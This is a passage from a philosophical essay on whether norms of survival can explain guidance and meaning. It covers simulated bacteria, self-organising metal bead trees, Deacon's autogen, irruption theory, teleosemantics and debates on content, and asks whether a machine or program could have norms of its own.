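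In 2012 the philosopher James Barham separated two problems that discussions of natural norms often conflate. The scope problem is to say which things have norms. The ground problem is to explain how a norm, which isn't a physical cause like heat or pressure, can influence what happens. Radiation shows why solving the scope problem isn't enough. A large dose of gamma rays is as bad for a person as boiling water, but people have no sense organ for it, so someone could stay in a contaminated room long enough to receive a fatal dose. If survival sets any norms, it sets one against staying in that room, yet this norm has no effect on what the person does.

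Barrett and colleagues, in *Adaptive Behavior*, propose a strict test for guidance. The organism must respond, at the time, to a difference between better and worse. It isn't enough that its behaviour happens to help, or that selection favoured the behaviour in its ancestors. They start from the vague discomfort that makes people shift in a chair before they know what is bothering them. The discomfort prompts a change without specifying a goal. They ask whether something without feelings could have a simpler version of this.

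### A blind swimmer

Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell swims much like Bickhard's bacterium. It keeps going while food increases and otherwise usually tumbles, but it makes small random errors in measuring the change. They started three cells at different distances from the richest spot. One swam towards the food but had started too far away, and it declined past the point of recovery. Another headed the wrong way twice but survived.

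They count behaviour as norm-following if its effect correlates positively with the normative field, which measures how much more food a declining cell needs. By this definition, the cell that died was following its norm in its last moments, while the cell that survived broke its norm twice. So a cell can die while following its norm or survive after breaking it, which some critics of enactivism had denied.

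But the cell's sensor responds only to food, not to the state of its metabolism, so a starving cell and a thriving one swim in the same way. Their swimming fits the norm only because more food is always better in this model. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge this, writing that a system "can follow a norm, yet do so blindly". They suggest that full agency might require the processes that set the norm to affect those that control behaviour.

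They also call norms "virtual". The normative field consists of facts about what would happen to the cell under other conditions, and nothing in the cell's present state corresponds to those facts. They conclude that it makes no sense to say the norms themselves cause anything. On this view, at most the metabolism that gives rise to the norm can influence the swimming. Whether that would be enough for guidance depends on what we expect a norm to do.

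### Steering by metabolism

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, had already simulated bacteria whose metabolism controls their movement. Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals. Each bacterium takes in raw material and a source of energy, which a catalyst inside it uses to make more of itself. The catalyst also decays. The bacterium has no sensors. Its chance of tumbling at any moment is proportional to the amount of catalyst, so a starving bacterium mostly travels in straight lines, and a well-fed one tumbles so often that it stays where it is.

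Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square and added a patch of food. The bacteria wandered until they reached the patch and then mostly stayed there. In another run, the experimenters also spread a second food thinly over the whole square. The bacteria could live on it wherever they were, so they no longer gathered at the patch.

In the most revealing run, bacteria gathered around two different foods in two corners. Halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical that stopped the bacteria from using one of the foods after taking it in. The bacteria drifted away from that corner and stayed in the other. The surroundings still contained as much of that food as before, so a bacterium guided by a sensor for it would have stayed and starved. Bacteria also moved away from a poison that blocked metabolism, though they had no sensor for it.

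Two further runs tested how the bacteria respond to their past and to mixed conditions. In one, a food was useless without an ingredient found only in a strip on the far side of the square. Bacteria that had crossed the strip gathered at the food, and the others ignored it. In the other run, raw material increased in one direction and energy in another, with a poisonous patch between them. The bacteria settled where the three together let their metabolism run well enough, rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

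Barrett and colleagues raise a worry about timescales. A cell's norms belong to its whole pattern of self-production, which takes time to unfold, while the motor that turns a bacterium's tail responds almost at once, so it is unclear how the motor could be sensitive to the pattern. The simulation answers this worry because the amount of catalyst reflects how well self-production has been going over time, and the motor only has to respond to that amount.

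*Behavioral metabolution* (2012), by the same team, applies the idea to a bacterium encountering a compound that opens up a new metabolic pathway. The coupling between metabolism and movement provides what the team calls an "in-the-moment, intrinsic evaluation" of the compound. So a bacterium could settle near a food that none of its ancestors had encountered, and past selection for eating that food couldn't explain why.

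However, the modellers decided that a well-fed bacterium would tumble. They also chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the effects they were interested in, and they describe the model as a proof of concept. Suppose they had reversed the link, so that bacteria tumbled when starving and ran when well fed. Metabolism would control movement just as closely, but the bacteria would leave food and settle where there was none. Joining metabolism and movement may therefore be necessary for guidance, as Barandiaran and Egbert suggest, but it can't be sufficient. The link also has to work in the right direction, and in nature it does, probably because cells with the reverse link died out.

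### Looking inward and outward

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, asked how well a cell would do if it responded only to its surroundings or only to its own state. The model resembles the one with the blind swimmer, except that a cell bursts if it grows too much, so more food is no longer always better. Egbert compared four ways of adjusting the food supply, tuned each so that the cell survived as often as possible, and ran each from many combinations of food and metabolic state.

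| What the cell responds to | How it fails or succeeds |
|---|---|
| Amount of food outside | A weak cell reduces its food to the usual target when it needs a brief surplus, and dies |
| Amount of metabolic product inside | A weak cell keeps increasing its food until it has recovered, then can't cut back in time and bursts |
| Whether the product is rising or falling | Survives from more starting points, but sometimes settles close to death |
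| The trend when the product is low, food when it is high | Survives from the most starting points and settles at a safer distance from death |

The cell that sensed only food survived from more starting points than the cell that sensed only its own metabolic product. This is a problem for the idea that behaviour follows a norm because the organism senses its own internal state. A cell's needs depend on both its state and its surroundings, so a cell that responds to only one of them will sometimes do the wrong thing. Egbert also points out that an outward sensor can respond to traces of a chemical too faint to affect metabolism. These traces may lead to a richer source, but a cell that senses only its own metabolism can't use them.

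Real bacteria seem to use both methods. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims towards some chemicals it can't use and ignores some that it can. Biologists concluded that its swimming doesn't depend on its metabolism. But *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, ignores useless substances that resemble its foods, and blocking its use of one food ends its attraction to that food but not to others. Even *E. coli* still shows limited chemotaxis after researchers remove most of its usual signalling machinery. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no account of a real system that joins norm-setting to norm-following as the enactivists require. *Azospirillum* may be the best place to look for one, although biologists have worked out only part of the mechanism.

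### Trees of metal beads

Another group, of ecological psychologists, who explain behaviour by the organism and its surroundings together, found lifelike behaviour in something far simpler than a cell. In a set-up that James Dixon and colleagues described in 2015, metal beads lie in a shallow dish with 60 millilitres of oil. The set-up applies 26 kilovolts between a source electrode and a grounded metal ring. The beads are scattered at first, but between about 40 and 45 seconds after the start, they join into a branching tree that attaches to the wall of the dish.

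The tree grows, and repairs itself when damaged. It moves towards sources of charge and changes shape to get round obstacles. It sweeps back and forth across the dish, collecting charge built up on the surface of the oil. Benjamin De Bari, Dixon and colleagues summarise its behaviour as a simple norm, "behave so as to persist".

They also measured how fast the system produces entropy. Electric current through the dish releases heat, and the rate of entropy production is roughly the heat released each second divided by the temperature. At a fixed voltage, the rate goes up with the current. It rose sharply when the tree formed, because the beads had made a better path for the current. The researchers explain the tree's later movements in the same way. According to a proposed principle of maximum entropy production, a system that a supply of energy keeps out of equilibrium tends towards states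 that use up the energy difference faster. Physicists disagree about how widely the principle holds, but we can suppose it holds here.

The tree then has a gradient to follow, because some arrangements of the beads carry more current than others, and the beads shift towards those that carry more. The tree usually persists as a result, but one could equally say that it persists only because a tree happens to be a good conductor. A simple test could separate persistence from high current. If someone laid a thick wire from the source to the ring, far more current would flow, so entropy production would jump. But the electric forces that hold the beads together would mostly disappear, and the tree would probably fall apart without anything in the system resisting it.

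When some bacteria starve, they form spores, whose metabolism almost stops. A spore produces much less entropy than an active cell and can survive for years. Spores would be hard to explain if bacteria simply moved to whatever state used up energy fastest.

Dixon distinguishes variables that the tree affects from those that affect the tree without being affected in return. The tree affects the charge on the oil by collecting it, but it doesn't affect the voltage, the size of the dish or the thickness of the oil. The more the experimenters' choices explain why following the gradient preserves the tree, the weaker the case for saying that the tree is looking after itself. A bacterium doesn't control the temperature of its pond either, so the boundary isn't sharp. But a bacterium builds the membrane, enzymes and motors that make its chemistry work in its favour, whereas the tree builds little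 besides its own shape.

### A shell that closes again

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon thinks that a real individual must use physical tendencies to preserve itself. He illustrates this with the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system simpler than any cell. It combines two processes that chemists know separately. One is reciprocal catalysis, in which two molecules each speed up the other's production. The other is self-assembly, in which molecules lock together into a shell, as they do in the outer shells of many viruses.

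Catalysis and shell formation would each soon stop without the other. The catalysts would drift apart or use up their ingredients, and the shell molecules would run out. In the autogen, catalysis produces shell molecules as a by-product. They are most plentiful where catalysis happens, so a shell tends to form around the catalysts and keep them together. If something breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out, meet fresh ingredients and make more shell molecules, and a new shell can close.

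Deacon argues that neither process runs to its natural end, because each limits the other. He thinks this mutual limitation constitutes the individual and directs its chemistry towards repair. The conditions that make the autogen's chemistry preserve it would therefore come from the autogen itself, which is not true of the metal tree.

Barrett and colleagues find this promising but too limited. An autogen can put itself back together, but as described it can't move towards better conditions or choose between two states in which it would survive. They also ask why its limits are ones that preserve it. Deacon answers that many combinations of molecules would form by chance, and those able to rebuild themselves would become more common. That explains why autogens exist, but it doesn't mean that an autogen ever responds in a particular way because that response is better. This second criticism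 may be too strict. If a cause has to produce the right response because it is right, and neither chemistry nor selection is allowed to explain the link, it is hard to see what could.

### Following something else

Barrett and colleagues conclude that an organism can use an existing gradient as a proxy for its own good, without having to detect that good itself. A proxy is easier to detect and usually rises and falls with what is good for the organism. Food was a proxy for viability in Barandiaran and Egbert's model, and current is roughly one for the metal tree. Barrett and colleagues set two conditions for a minimal form of norm-following. First, the organism's tendency to follow the gradient must come from the same activity that maintains the organism, and must roughly match what it needs. Second, the variables that direct this tendency must belong to the organism and not to an experimenter's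 set-up.

This is a sensible way to weaken the requirement, because no organism could detect everything that affects its survival. It also allows for mistakes, as when *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it can't use because the proxy it follows doesn't match what is good for it. People are limited too, since their bodies provide no useful proxy for radiation until the damage is under way, and they have had to build instruments to detect it.

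It is less clear what makes a gradient a proxy for the organism's good rather than just a correlate of it. Barrett and colleagues say that an organism gives the gradient this role by using it to maintain itself. They regard explanations by past selection as insufficient, but the obvious explanation of why a cell uses a chemical that its receptor detects is that its ancestors survived by doing so. Egbert's bacteria come closer to passing their test. Such a bacterium stays at a food because the food is sustaining its metabolism now, which is nearly the same fact as the food being good for it.

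### Does meaning do anything?

A physicist could describe those bacteria without mentioning what is good for them. When the catalyst reaches a certain concentration, the chance of tumbling rises and the bacterium stays put. Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, use this to object to enactivism, their own school. They agree with other enactivists that things matter to a living being because its existence is precarious. But they argue that if physical processes already fix everything an organism will do, meaning as such would have no effect on its behavior, even if it existed.

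Froese and Taguchi trace the difficulty back to Jonas, who held that an organism's existence is its own doing. They ask why, in a deterministic universe, we should say that an organism does anything rather than merely undergoes it. They compare an organism whose movements are all determined to a swimmer carried by the waves, who may understand why she is moving but isn't acting.

Froese and Taguchi describe three ways to fit the mind into nature. Cognitive scientists add mental representations to the physical account. Many enactivists identify the mind with the activity of brain, body and world. Froese and Taguchi prefer to deny that physical facts completely determine what living things do. On this view, an outside observer could detect an organism's subjective side only as a gap in what physics can predict.

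They suggest an experiment modelled on the two-slit experiment in quantum physics, in which an organism has to pass through one of two identical openings in a wall. They predict that nobody could ever foretell which one it will take on a given trial, however simple the organism and however much the observers know. This is a strange test for their purpose, because the organism has no reason to prefer either opening, so meaning can't contribute to its choice. An animal's behaviour often becomes easier to predict when something matters to it. For example, a hungry dog will usually go through the opening with food behind it.

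Indeterminism also doesn't solve the original problem. Suppose that, according to physics, an animal has a 50% chance of turning left. If it turns left about 500 times in 1,000 trials, physics explains the pattern and meaning adds nothing. If what matters to the animal raises the number to 700, the physicists' probabilities were wrong. Meaning would then have an effect, but only because the laws of physics fail inside living things, which is a much bolder claim than indeterminism.

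In a published report on Froese and Taguchi's paper, one referee imagined an artificial agent that makes decisions with a quantum device and understands nothing of what it does. Froese and Taguchi accept that indeterminacy isn't sufficient for meaning, but they insist it is necessary, because a complete deterministic explanation would leave no room for meaning. They also say they have described only how an intention could make a difference in principle, not how it does so.

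### Irruptions

In 2023 Froese developed this position into irruption theory. He assumes that an agent's motivations, as such, make a difference to its behaviour, and adds that no measurement of the body could reveal a motivation as such. An observer can therefore detect a motivation's influence only indirectly, as bodily activity that earlier bodily states don't fully determine. Froese calls such an event an irruption. On this theory, the more an agent's motivation is involved in what it does, the less predictable its physiology should be.

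The theory has a measurable consequence, because information theory quantifies unpredictability as entropy. Froese points to studies that link action, thought and consciousness to higher entropy in brain activity. For example, brain recordings are generally more varied when people are awake than when they are in deep sleep or under general anaesthesia. Arbitrary disturbances would not necessarily ruin a person's behaviour. Froese cites computer models in which some networks settle into better states overall if something occasionally knocks them out of their current state.

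The evidence fits irruption theory but gives little reason to believe it, because varied activity can still be fully determined. A computer's pseudorandom number generator produces digits that pass many tests for randomness, though its program and starting number determine every one. A waking brain's activity may be more varied simply because the brain is doing more things. Psychedelic drugs also make brain signals more varied, but that hardly suggests people are more motivated while taking them. In the network models, any source of disturbance works equally well, including a pseudorandom one, so the benefit doesn't depend on motivation. To support the theory, researchers would need to find unpredictability that physical causes can't explain and that varies with motivation.

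### Making a difference without a gap

Even if physics fixes an organism's behaviour, many philosophers would say it doesn't follow that meaning makes no difference. One reply is that a cause is something that, if changed, would change the effect. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, which pecks when it is shown a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to produce the peck, but it would be misleading to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was scarlet and not because it was red, since it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle but not at a blue one. The triangle's redness still made a difference, because being scarlet is one way of being red.

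By this standard, the usefulness of a food affects what Egbert's bacteria do. When the experimenters made one food unusable, the bacteria left it, although there was just as much of it around them. Barandiaran and Egbert's swimmer, which senses only the amount of food, would have kept swimming towards it. So the difference between blind and guided behaviour can be real in a system that follows fixed rules, and an experimenter can test for it. This holds whether the tumbling is truly random or comes from a pseudorandom generator.

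Froese and Taguchi could reply that the catalyst caused the bacterium's behavior and that its meaning for the bacterium had no effect. This reply fails if "good for the bacterium" means only contributing to its self-maintenance, because a rising level of catalyst is part of that contribution. If they mean what things are like from the bacterium's own perspective, the example can't settle the matter. But then they first need a reason to believe that a bacterium has such a perspective, and a gap in physics wouldn't provide one.

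Dretske offered a different answer in the 1980s. Pressing a doorbell's button makes the bell ring, but an electrician's wiring explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. Dretske held that meaning has a similar role in explaining behavior. What a state indicates about the world explains, through learning, why the brain formed connections by which that state produces one movement and not another. This requires no break in the chain of physical causes. Its weakness is that meaning has its effect in the past, when the connections formed, so the account won't satisfy critics who want meaning to guide an action as it happens.

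Computationalists have the same problem. Haugeland's chess computer can move a printer without any mystery because its parts respond only to the shapes of symbols, not to what they mean. If physical causes leave no role for meaning in a bacterium's behavior, they leave none in a computer's either. The problem is worse for computationalists who say that a state's content depends on its history. Davidson and Swampman would write the same sentences, but on that view only Davidson would mean anything by them, so the meaning seems to contribute nothing to the writing.

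Dretske's answer could also apply to language models. If training strengthened the states that lead a model to answer "Canberra", and did so because Canberra is the capital of Australia, then the fact that Canberra is the capital is part of the explanation of why the model has those states.

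## Can norms of survival explain the meaning of thoughts and words?

Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without it. By contrast, a woman who believes that 91 is a prime number (divisible only by 1 and itself) is wrong because 7 × 13 is 91. She is wrong whether or not the mistake ever harms her, and it could even do her good. If a quizmaster has the same wrong answer on his card, she wins the prize and eats better that week.

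Sugar can be good for a bacterium and bad for a diabetic, but whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on who is considering it. An enactivist who wants to trace all meaning back to self-maintenance has to explain how living things got from standards that depend on the organism to standards that don't. Pointing out that true beliefs are usually useful doesn't help much, because the belief that 91 is prime would be just as false if it were useful every day.

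### Habits that maintain themselves

Xabier Barandiaran, who built the model of the starving cell with Egbert, thinks metabolism sets too few norms to cover even fairly simple behaviour. Someone can play backgammon well or badly without any effect on her metabolism. If experimenters artificially made a man thirsty when water would do his body no good, reaching for a glass and missing it would still be a failure. Barandiaran therefore looks for a second self-maintaining system in animals, made up of habits.

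Barandiaran defines a habit as a self-sustaining pattern of coordination between sensing and moving. Riding a bicycle, for example, strengthens the connections in the rider's nervous system that make riding possible, and those connections make her more likely to ride again. The habit is precarious because the skill fades without practice. It also has viability conditions, such as how often she must ride and how different a new bicycle can be from her old one. Barandiaran developed the idea with Di Paolo and Thomas Buhrmann in the book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), and has built simulated robots to illustrate it.

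Habits support, compete with and interrupt one another. On Barandiaran's view, an animal has a mental life once it regulates its behaviour to keep the whole network of habits going, and its basic norm is to act in ways that preserve its ability to act. He wants this norm as well as the biological one because behaviour can go badly while metabolism is fine. For example, people who put on goggles that turn everything upside down reach in the wrong direction and bump into furniture until they adapt after some days.

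*Bringing Forth Within* includes the objection that self-maintenance presupposes something to maintain, so it can't explain how anyone acquires a new habit. Barandiaran could say that how we acquire a habit is a separate question from what makes us perform it well or badly. But a beginner who keeps falling off her bicycle is already riding badly, even though she doesn't yet have a habit for the falls to threaten.

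Beliefs are even harder to explain this way. Suppose the woman tests any number above 5 by dividing it by 2, 3 and 5, and calls it prime if none of them works. Below 100 the test fails only for 49, 77 and 91, so it serves her well and she keeps using it. If the only standard is whether the habit keeps going, she makes no mistake when she concludes that 91 is prime. If she later works out that 7 × 13 is 91, two of her habits conflict, and she has to change something. She could end the conflict by improving her test, but also by distrusting her multiplication or avoiding thinking about 91. So coherence among her habits doesn't determine which of them is mistaken. Barandiaran doesn't claim that it does. He places his norms between metabolism and social life, and leaves room for society to add others.

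Bickhard's idea that error is a failed anticipation gets closer. Somebody who thinks that 91 is prime should expect to fail if she tries to arrange 91 pebbles in equal rows, with more than one row and more than one pebble in each. When she manages 7 rows of 13, she discovers her error, whether or not it affects her survival. But beliefs about numbers too large for anyone to lay out in pebbles are also true or false. To cover these, Bickhard would have to appeal to what would happen if somebody laid out the pebbles without making a mistake, and that brings back Kripke's question of what counts as a mistake.

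### Standards outside the agent

When two people meet in a corridor, both may step to the same side, then both to the other, and keep blocking each other although neither wants to. Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue from cases like this that an interaction can sustain itself even when its participants don't want it to. They call what people do in such interactions participatory sense-making. According to *Levels and Norm-Development*, these shared patterns can permanently alter the norms each participant follows when acting alone.

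Mojica (2021) argues in *The enactive naturalization of normativity* that enactivists haven't explained how a living thing that acts fundamentally to maintain itself could be moved by a norm that isn't its own. Enactivists usually answer that people have social identities to maintain as well as bodies. A lawyer, for instance, has to keep acting as a lawyer to remain one. Mojica objects that this makes following any social norm a way of looking after oneself, so it is unclear how genuine social interaction could arise. People also acquire habits that have no bearing on who they are, which this answer doesn't explain.

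She instead separates an agent's point of view from the standard by which its actions succeed or fail. She still derives the point of view from the agent's self-maintenance, but the standard comes from whatever self-maintaining system the interaction belongs to, which may not be the agent. That system is the bacterium when a bacterium swims towards sugar, but it is the dance when two people dance, so a dancer can get a step wrong even if the mistake does her no harm. In *One Body Four Types of Mind*, Mojica extends this to social practices, where an action is meaningful if it fits a shared pattern and so keeps the person in a community whose members can interact with her.

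This explains how the woman can be wrong about 91 while her own life goes well, because the standard isn't hers. But the practice may be going well too. Suppose a whole village uses the test with 2, 3 and 5. They nod when someone says that 91 is prime and give odd looks to anyone who denies it. If the right answer were whatever kept the practice going, or kept people in it, then 91 would be prime in that village.

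Mojica could reply that the practice determines only what "prime" means, and that arithmetic then determines whether 91 is prime. The villagers sometimes share 91 loaves among 7 families, 13 to each, so by their own way of dividing things they are wrong to call 91 prime. This is a much better account, but it explains why the belief is false by how the villagers use their words, not by how their practice maintains itself. Kripke's question also applies to the village, which, like the calculator, has dealt with only finitely many numbers.

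### The hard problem of content

Some enactivists don't try to derive truth from survival. In *Evolving Enactivism*, the philosophers Hutto and Myin (2017) think that basic minds have no content. They model basic cognition on the activities of living systems, which interact with things without representing them. The hard problem of content, as they call it, is to explain, using only what natural science recognises, how any state could represent the world as being a certain way and so be true or false.

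They think correlation isn't enough for meaning. Smoke carries information about fire, and fire about smoke, but neither is true or false. They accept that natural selection adds a norm, because a frog that strikes at a pellet has failed at something its ancestors survived by doing. But they say we can explain this failure without supposing that the frog represents anything. They also think truth requires another kind of norm, which people create when they "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves" (the phrase is Huw Price's).

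A related argument is that what people believe depends on how they think of things, whereas selection works on effects that don't depend on this. The woman believes that 91 is prime but would deny that 7 × 13 is prime, although these are the same number. Sugar feeds a bacterium however anyone describes it. Abramova and Villalobos explain that this difference is one reason why Hutto and his colleague Glenda Satne think selection can determine which things a creature responds to, but not how the creature represents them.

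Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, therefore propose that philosophers stop trying to reduce content to something physical or biological and instead explain how it arose. They argue that it arose with social practices. But people need minds to take part in a practice, so content can't have begun with practices if every mind already has it. Hutto and Satne avoid this circularity by denying that every mind has content. On their view, a baby can follow her mother's gaze and copy her gestures without representing anything.

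Accounts of language face the same circularity. If children began by learning rules, they would already need a language to understand them. *Rules as Resources* suggests that children first learn to talk in regular ways, then learn to talk about talking, and only then see what they were already doing as following rules. Arithmetic fits this account fairly well, since children share out sweets long before they can say that somebody has divided wrongly.

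Critics object that the hard problem must apply to social practices too. If correlation and selection can't produce truth, it isn't obvious why nods and frowns should. Hutto and Myin answer that the problem is insoluble only for people who use too narrow a range of resources, whereas they can draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences. This answer is weak by itself, because drawing on more sciences doesn't identify the fact that makes a claim true or false. They could add that people who make claims let others check them. If a woman says that 91 is prime and somebody finds that 7 divides it, she has to take back what she said, whereas a bacterium has made no claim to take back. This seems to me a real difference, though people already committed to the view that frogs have contentful states may not accept it.

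Abramova and Villalobos accept that philosophers should look for the origins of content, but they object to starting from directedness without content because they think observers only project purposes onto organisms. An iron bowl reacts with oxygen and water but not with most other substances, and it keeps its shape while it rusts, yet nobody thinks it is directed at oxygen. Hutto and Satne can reply that frogs, unlike bowls, have ancestors whose responses helped them survive. This gives them a reason to treat frogs and bowls differently, but it makes directedness depend on history.

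Hutto and Myin also admit that their account has a kink, because minds with content have properties found nowhere else in nature. In *From Deed to Word*, Danièle Moyal-Sharrock uses Wittgenstein to argue that there is no kink, since practices that involve content are only a further extension of action. Wittgenstein suggested, for example, that a child learns to say that something hurts in place of crying. This is plausible for pain, but it is harder to see what behavior "91 is prime" could have replaced.

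### Shopping lists and records

Enactivists who defend sense-making think Hutto and Myin attribute too little to basic minds. Hutto and Myin suspect that anyone who says sugar has meaning for a bacterium is reintroducing content. Barandiaran answers that something can be directed at a goal only if there are conditions under which it succeeds. These conditions follow from how the organism maintains itself or its habits, so they don't have to exist as a rule or message inside the organism. For him, what something means to an agent is its use to that agent, and no inner state has to carry this meaning.

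An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helps show what this reply achieves. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A bacterium's search for sugar is like the shopping, because it succeeds by bringing something about, whereas the belief that 91 is prime is like the detective's record, because it has to match how things already are. Barandiaran gives a good account of how there can be success and failure without content, but it covers only success at bringing something about, not the accuracy of beliefs.

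Teleosemantics, which bases content on what selection favoured, offers a link between survival and meaning, since an animal often needs an accurate record to get what it wants. Desert ants wander in search of food and then walk straight home. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf caught ants that had reached a feeder and glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts. On the way home, these ants walked well past the correct distance before looking for the nest. When they later made the whole trip on stilts, they judged the distance correctly. Apparently, some inner state of the ant keeps track of its steps, and the stilts had made each step longer. A teleosemanticist can say, without appealing to any social practice, that this state has the function of matching the distance home and that it misrepresented that distance on the first trip.

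Hutto and Myin could accept all these facts and say that the ant's inner state failed at its job without being false. The disagreement is then partly about which failures should be called false. But Coelho Mollo argues in *Being clear on content* (2015) that cognitive science needs a kind of content that falls short of belief and desire, and that Hutto and Satne leave no room for it. He concludes that they can avoid this objection only by rejecting representation in basic minds, so their proposal depends on that more radical view. In *Content, Control and Display* (2015), Kim Sterelny also reverses part of the order of events they propose. He suggests that our ancestors already controlled their behaviour with increasingly complex representations, and that practices of interpreting one another grew out of these.

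The ants make teleosemantics the more convincing position on simple content, because it is difficult to explain why their walk on stilts went wrong without mentioning the distance that something in them was supposed to match. Norms of survival don't explain thoughts about prime numbers as easily. An ant that misjudges the way home may die, but mistaking 91 for a prime made no difference to whether our ancestors survived. Selection may have given people the ability to count and to learn words, but they needed a shared practice to think about primes. Teleosemanticists therefore probably need social practices too, and they disagree with Hutto and Satne mainly about what came before those practices.

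### Computation for content, life for mattering

Computational theories were meant to explain how a physical system can reason, for example by inferring that 91 is not prime because it is 7 × 13. Norms of survival don't explain why this inference is correct, since it is correct whether or not the person making it is starving. They might explain why anything matters to that person, which a theory of correct reasoning leaves out. The life-based view therefore answers a different question from what gives thoughts their content. It competes with computational theories of content only if enactivists add that content arises from what matters to an organism, and their proposals so far don't show this for beliefs like the one about 91.

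The questions are still connected, since what matters to her influences which thoughts she has, though not which of them are true. Endlessly many conclusions follow from the fact that 91 is 7 × 13, and nearly all are useless to her. She wonders whether 91 is prime because she is in a quiz and wants to win.

One could therefore try to combine the two views by using computation to explain content and life to explain why things matter. Several philosophers have proposed something similar, but they divide the explanation differently. Piccinini explains the functions of computing mechanisms as regular contributions to the goals of organisms, such as survival. On his account, life helps to determine when a computation has gone wrong, as well as what matters. Tomasz Korbak's *Computational Enactivism under the Free Energy Principle* (2021) argues that organisms keep themselves going by a process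 that is also a kind of statistical inference, so computation and self-maintenance are two correct descriptions of one process. Joseph Rouse distinguishes the norms of biological purpose from the norms of what speakers commit themselves to, so his division is between life and social practice.

The simple version of the division has a problem, because what a state is about also seems to depend on its causes, its history or a shared language. A defender could accept this and say that computation explains how thoughts lead to other thoughts, while these other factors explain what the thoughts are about.

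It is also not enough for one system to have both halves. A tortoise with a calculator strapped to it combines a living thing with a display that shows sums, but the sums don't matter to the tortoise. In a comment on Hutto and Myin's work, the philosopher Carl Sachs raises a similar worry about dividing minds into a basic part and a part with content. He borrows a comparison from Mark Lance to chessboxing, a sport in which opponents alternate between chess and boxing. But when people see that a berry is ripe, they don't seem to alternate between two activities.

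To avoid this problem, the contents have to guide what the living thing does, and its needs have to influence which contents it forms. This happens when a hungry hiker notices some berries, remembers that they are poisonous and walks on. The link is looser when a mathematician considers whether 91 is prime. She may care a great deal about the answer, although her survival doesn't depend on it and nobody else will ever check. Even if only living things can care about anything, that wouldn't explain why she cares about this.

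A computational functionalist who accepts the division must give up the claim that the right computation is enough for everything in a mind, unless computing can also give a system needs.

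## Could a machine or a program have norms of its own?

A bacterium needs sugar because of the way its parts produce one another, and a functionalist can ask why those parts have to be biological. If needs come from self-maintenance, and self-maintenance is a kind of organisation, something made of metal or plastic might have needs too. Many critics of computation accept this but deny that a system could acquire needs just by running a program.

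### Is enactivism a kind of functionalism?

Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, argues that enactivists are functionalists without admitting it. Autopoiesis is already a kind of organisation, not chemistry, but it includes a self-made boundary. That suits a single cell but not an animal, since skin doesn't take in food as a cell's membrane does. Later enactivists therefore relied on the broader idea of autonomy, which requires only that a system's processes depend on and regenerate one another. Gonçalves regards this as a typical functionalist move because it puts organisation before structure. On his view, anything with the right organisation would be alive and have a mind, whatever it was made of.

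He counts a person and her notebook as one autonomous system, maintained by her reading, writing and remembering. This makes autonomy too broad to explain norms. A notebook left in a drawer for a year is still a notebook, whereas an enzyme outside its cell soon breaks down and isn't replaced.

His main claim is convincing, but it doesn't bring enactivism as close to computational functionalism as one might expect. Piccinini points out that some things can be made of many materials but must still have particular physical effects. A mousetrap may be wood, steel or glue, but it has to catch mice. An adding machine only needs states that differ from one another in the right ways, which gears, voltages or dominoes can all provide. Metabolism is like the mousetrap, because it might occur in an unfamiliar chemistry but would still have to take in matter and energy and turn them into the system's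 own parts. So an enactivist can be a functionalist about life and still deny that computation alone is enough for it.

The philosopher Margaret Boden took up a similar question in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), where she distinguished three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy. In a stronger sense, it must also store energy and budget it among its activities. In the strongest, it uses that energy to build and maintain its own body. The table applies these senses to four things that might have norms of their own.

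| Candidate | Depends on energy | Stores and budgets energy | Builds and maintains its body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program running on a computer | Yes, through the computer | No | No |
| A simulated organism | Yes, through the computer | Only in the simulation | Only in the simulation |
| A robot that finds its own charger | Yes | Yes | No |
| An artificial cell that makes its own parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

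Boden concluded that the strongest sense of metabolism excludes simulated creatures and familiar kinds of robot from being alive, but would allow artificial life based on biochemistry. She was asking about life, and a functionalist can say that norms require less. The robot is the hardest case because it has something like hunger, in that it will stop moving if it doesn't recharge. But a robot with a flat battery is still a robot, and its parts hardly decay any faster than before, whereas a bacterium needs food to continue existing.

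### Simulated hunger

A simulated bacterium can swim towards simulated sugar, shrink when it finds none and disappear from the model. Critics say that nothing has eaten or starved, just as nothing gets wet in Searle's simulated rainstorm. The comparison works only for processes that, unlike addition, require particular physical effects. Eating is one of them, so if having needs means having to eat, the simulated bacterium has none. The comparison won't persuade a functionalist who thinks that having needs means ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking.

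Bishop and Nasuto try to settle such cases with a criterion of physical identity, under which a system instantiates a process only if what physically happens in it is that process and not a model of it. They illustrate this with *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when tapped, but less often after many taps. In 2026 Deepa Rajan and colleagues traced this change to calcium signals and to enzymes that alter the receptors on the cell's surface. Bishop and Nasuto say that these chemical changes are the learning itself, not a description of it.

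This seems right about *Stentor*, but one can say the same of a neural network. Training physically changes a computer's memory, which alters how the computer responds later, so the network learns and doesn't merely model learning. The criterion helps only once we know which physical process constitutes having norms. Bishop and Nasuto also allow that different physical processes might constitute consciousness in different systems, so they can't rule out a chip just because it is physically unlike a cell.

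A simulation can also affect whether it keeps running. Suppose an engineer puts the computer that simulates the bacterium inside a wheeled machine. When simulated food runs low, the program steers the machine to a real charging point. If it steers badly, the battery runs down and the simulation stops. The program now helps keep itself running, which it didn't do when the computer was plugged into a wall. The simulated bacterium has become the controller of a self-regulating robot. Whether the robot has needs is still open, but pointing out that simulated food isn't food no longer answers the question.

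### Rosen's circle

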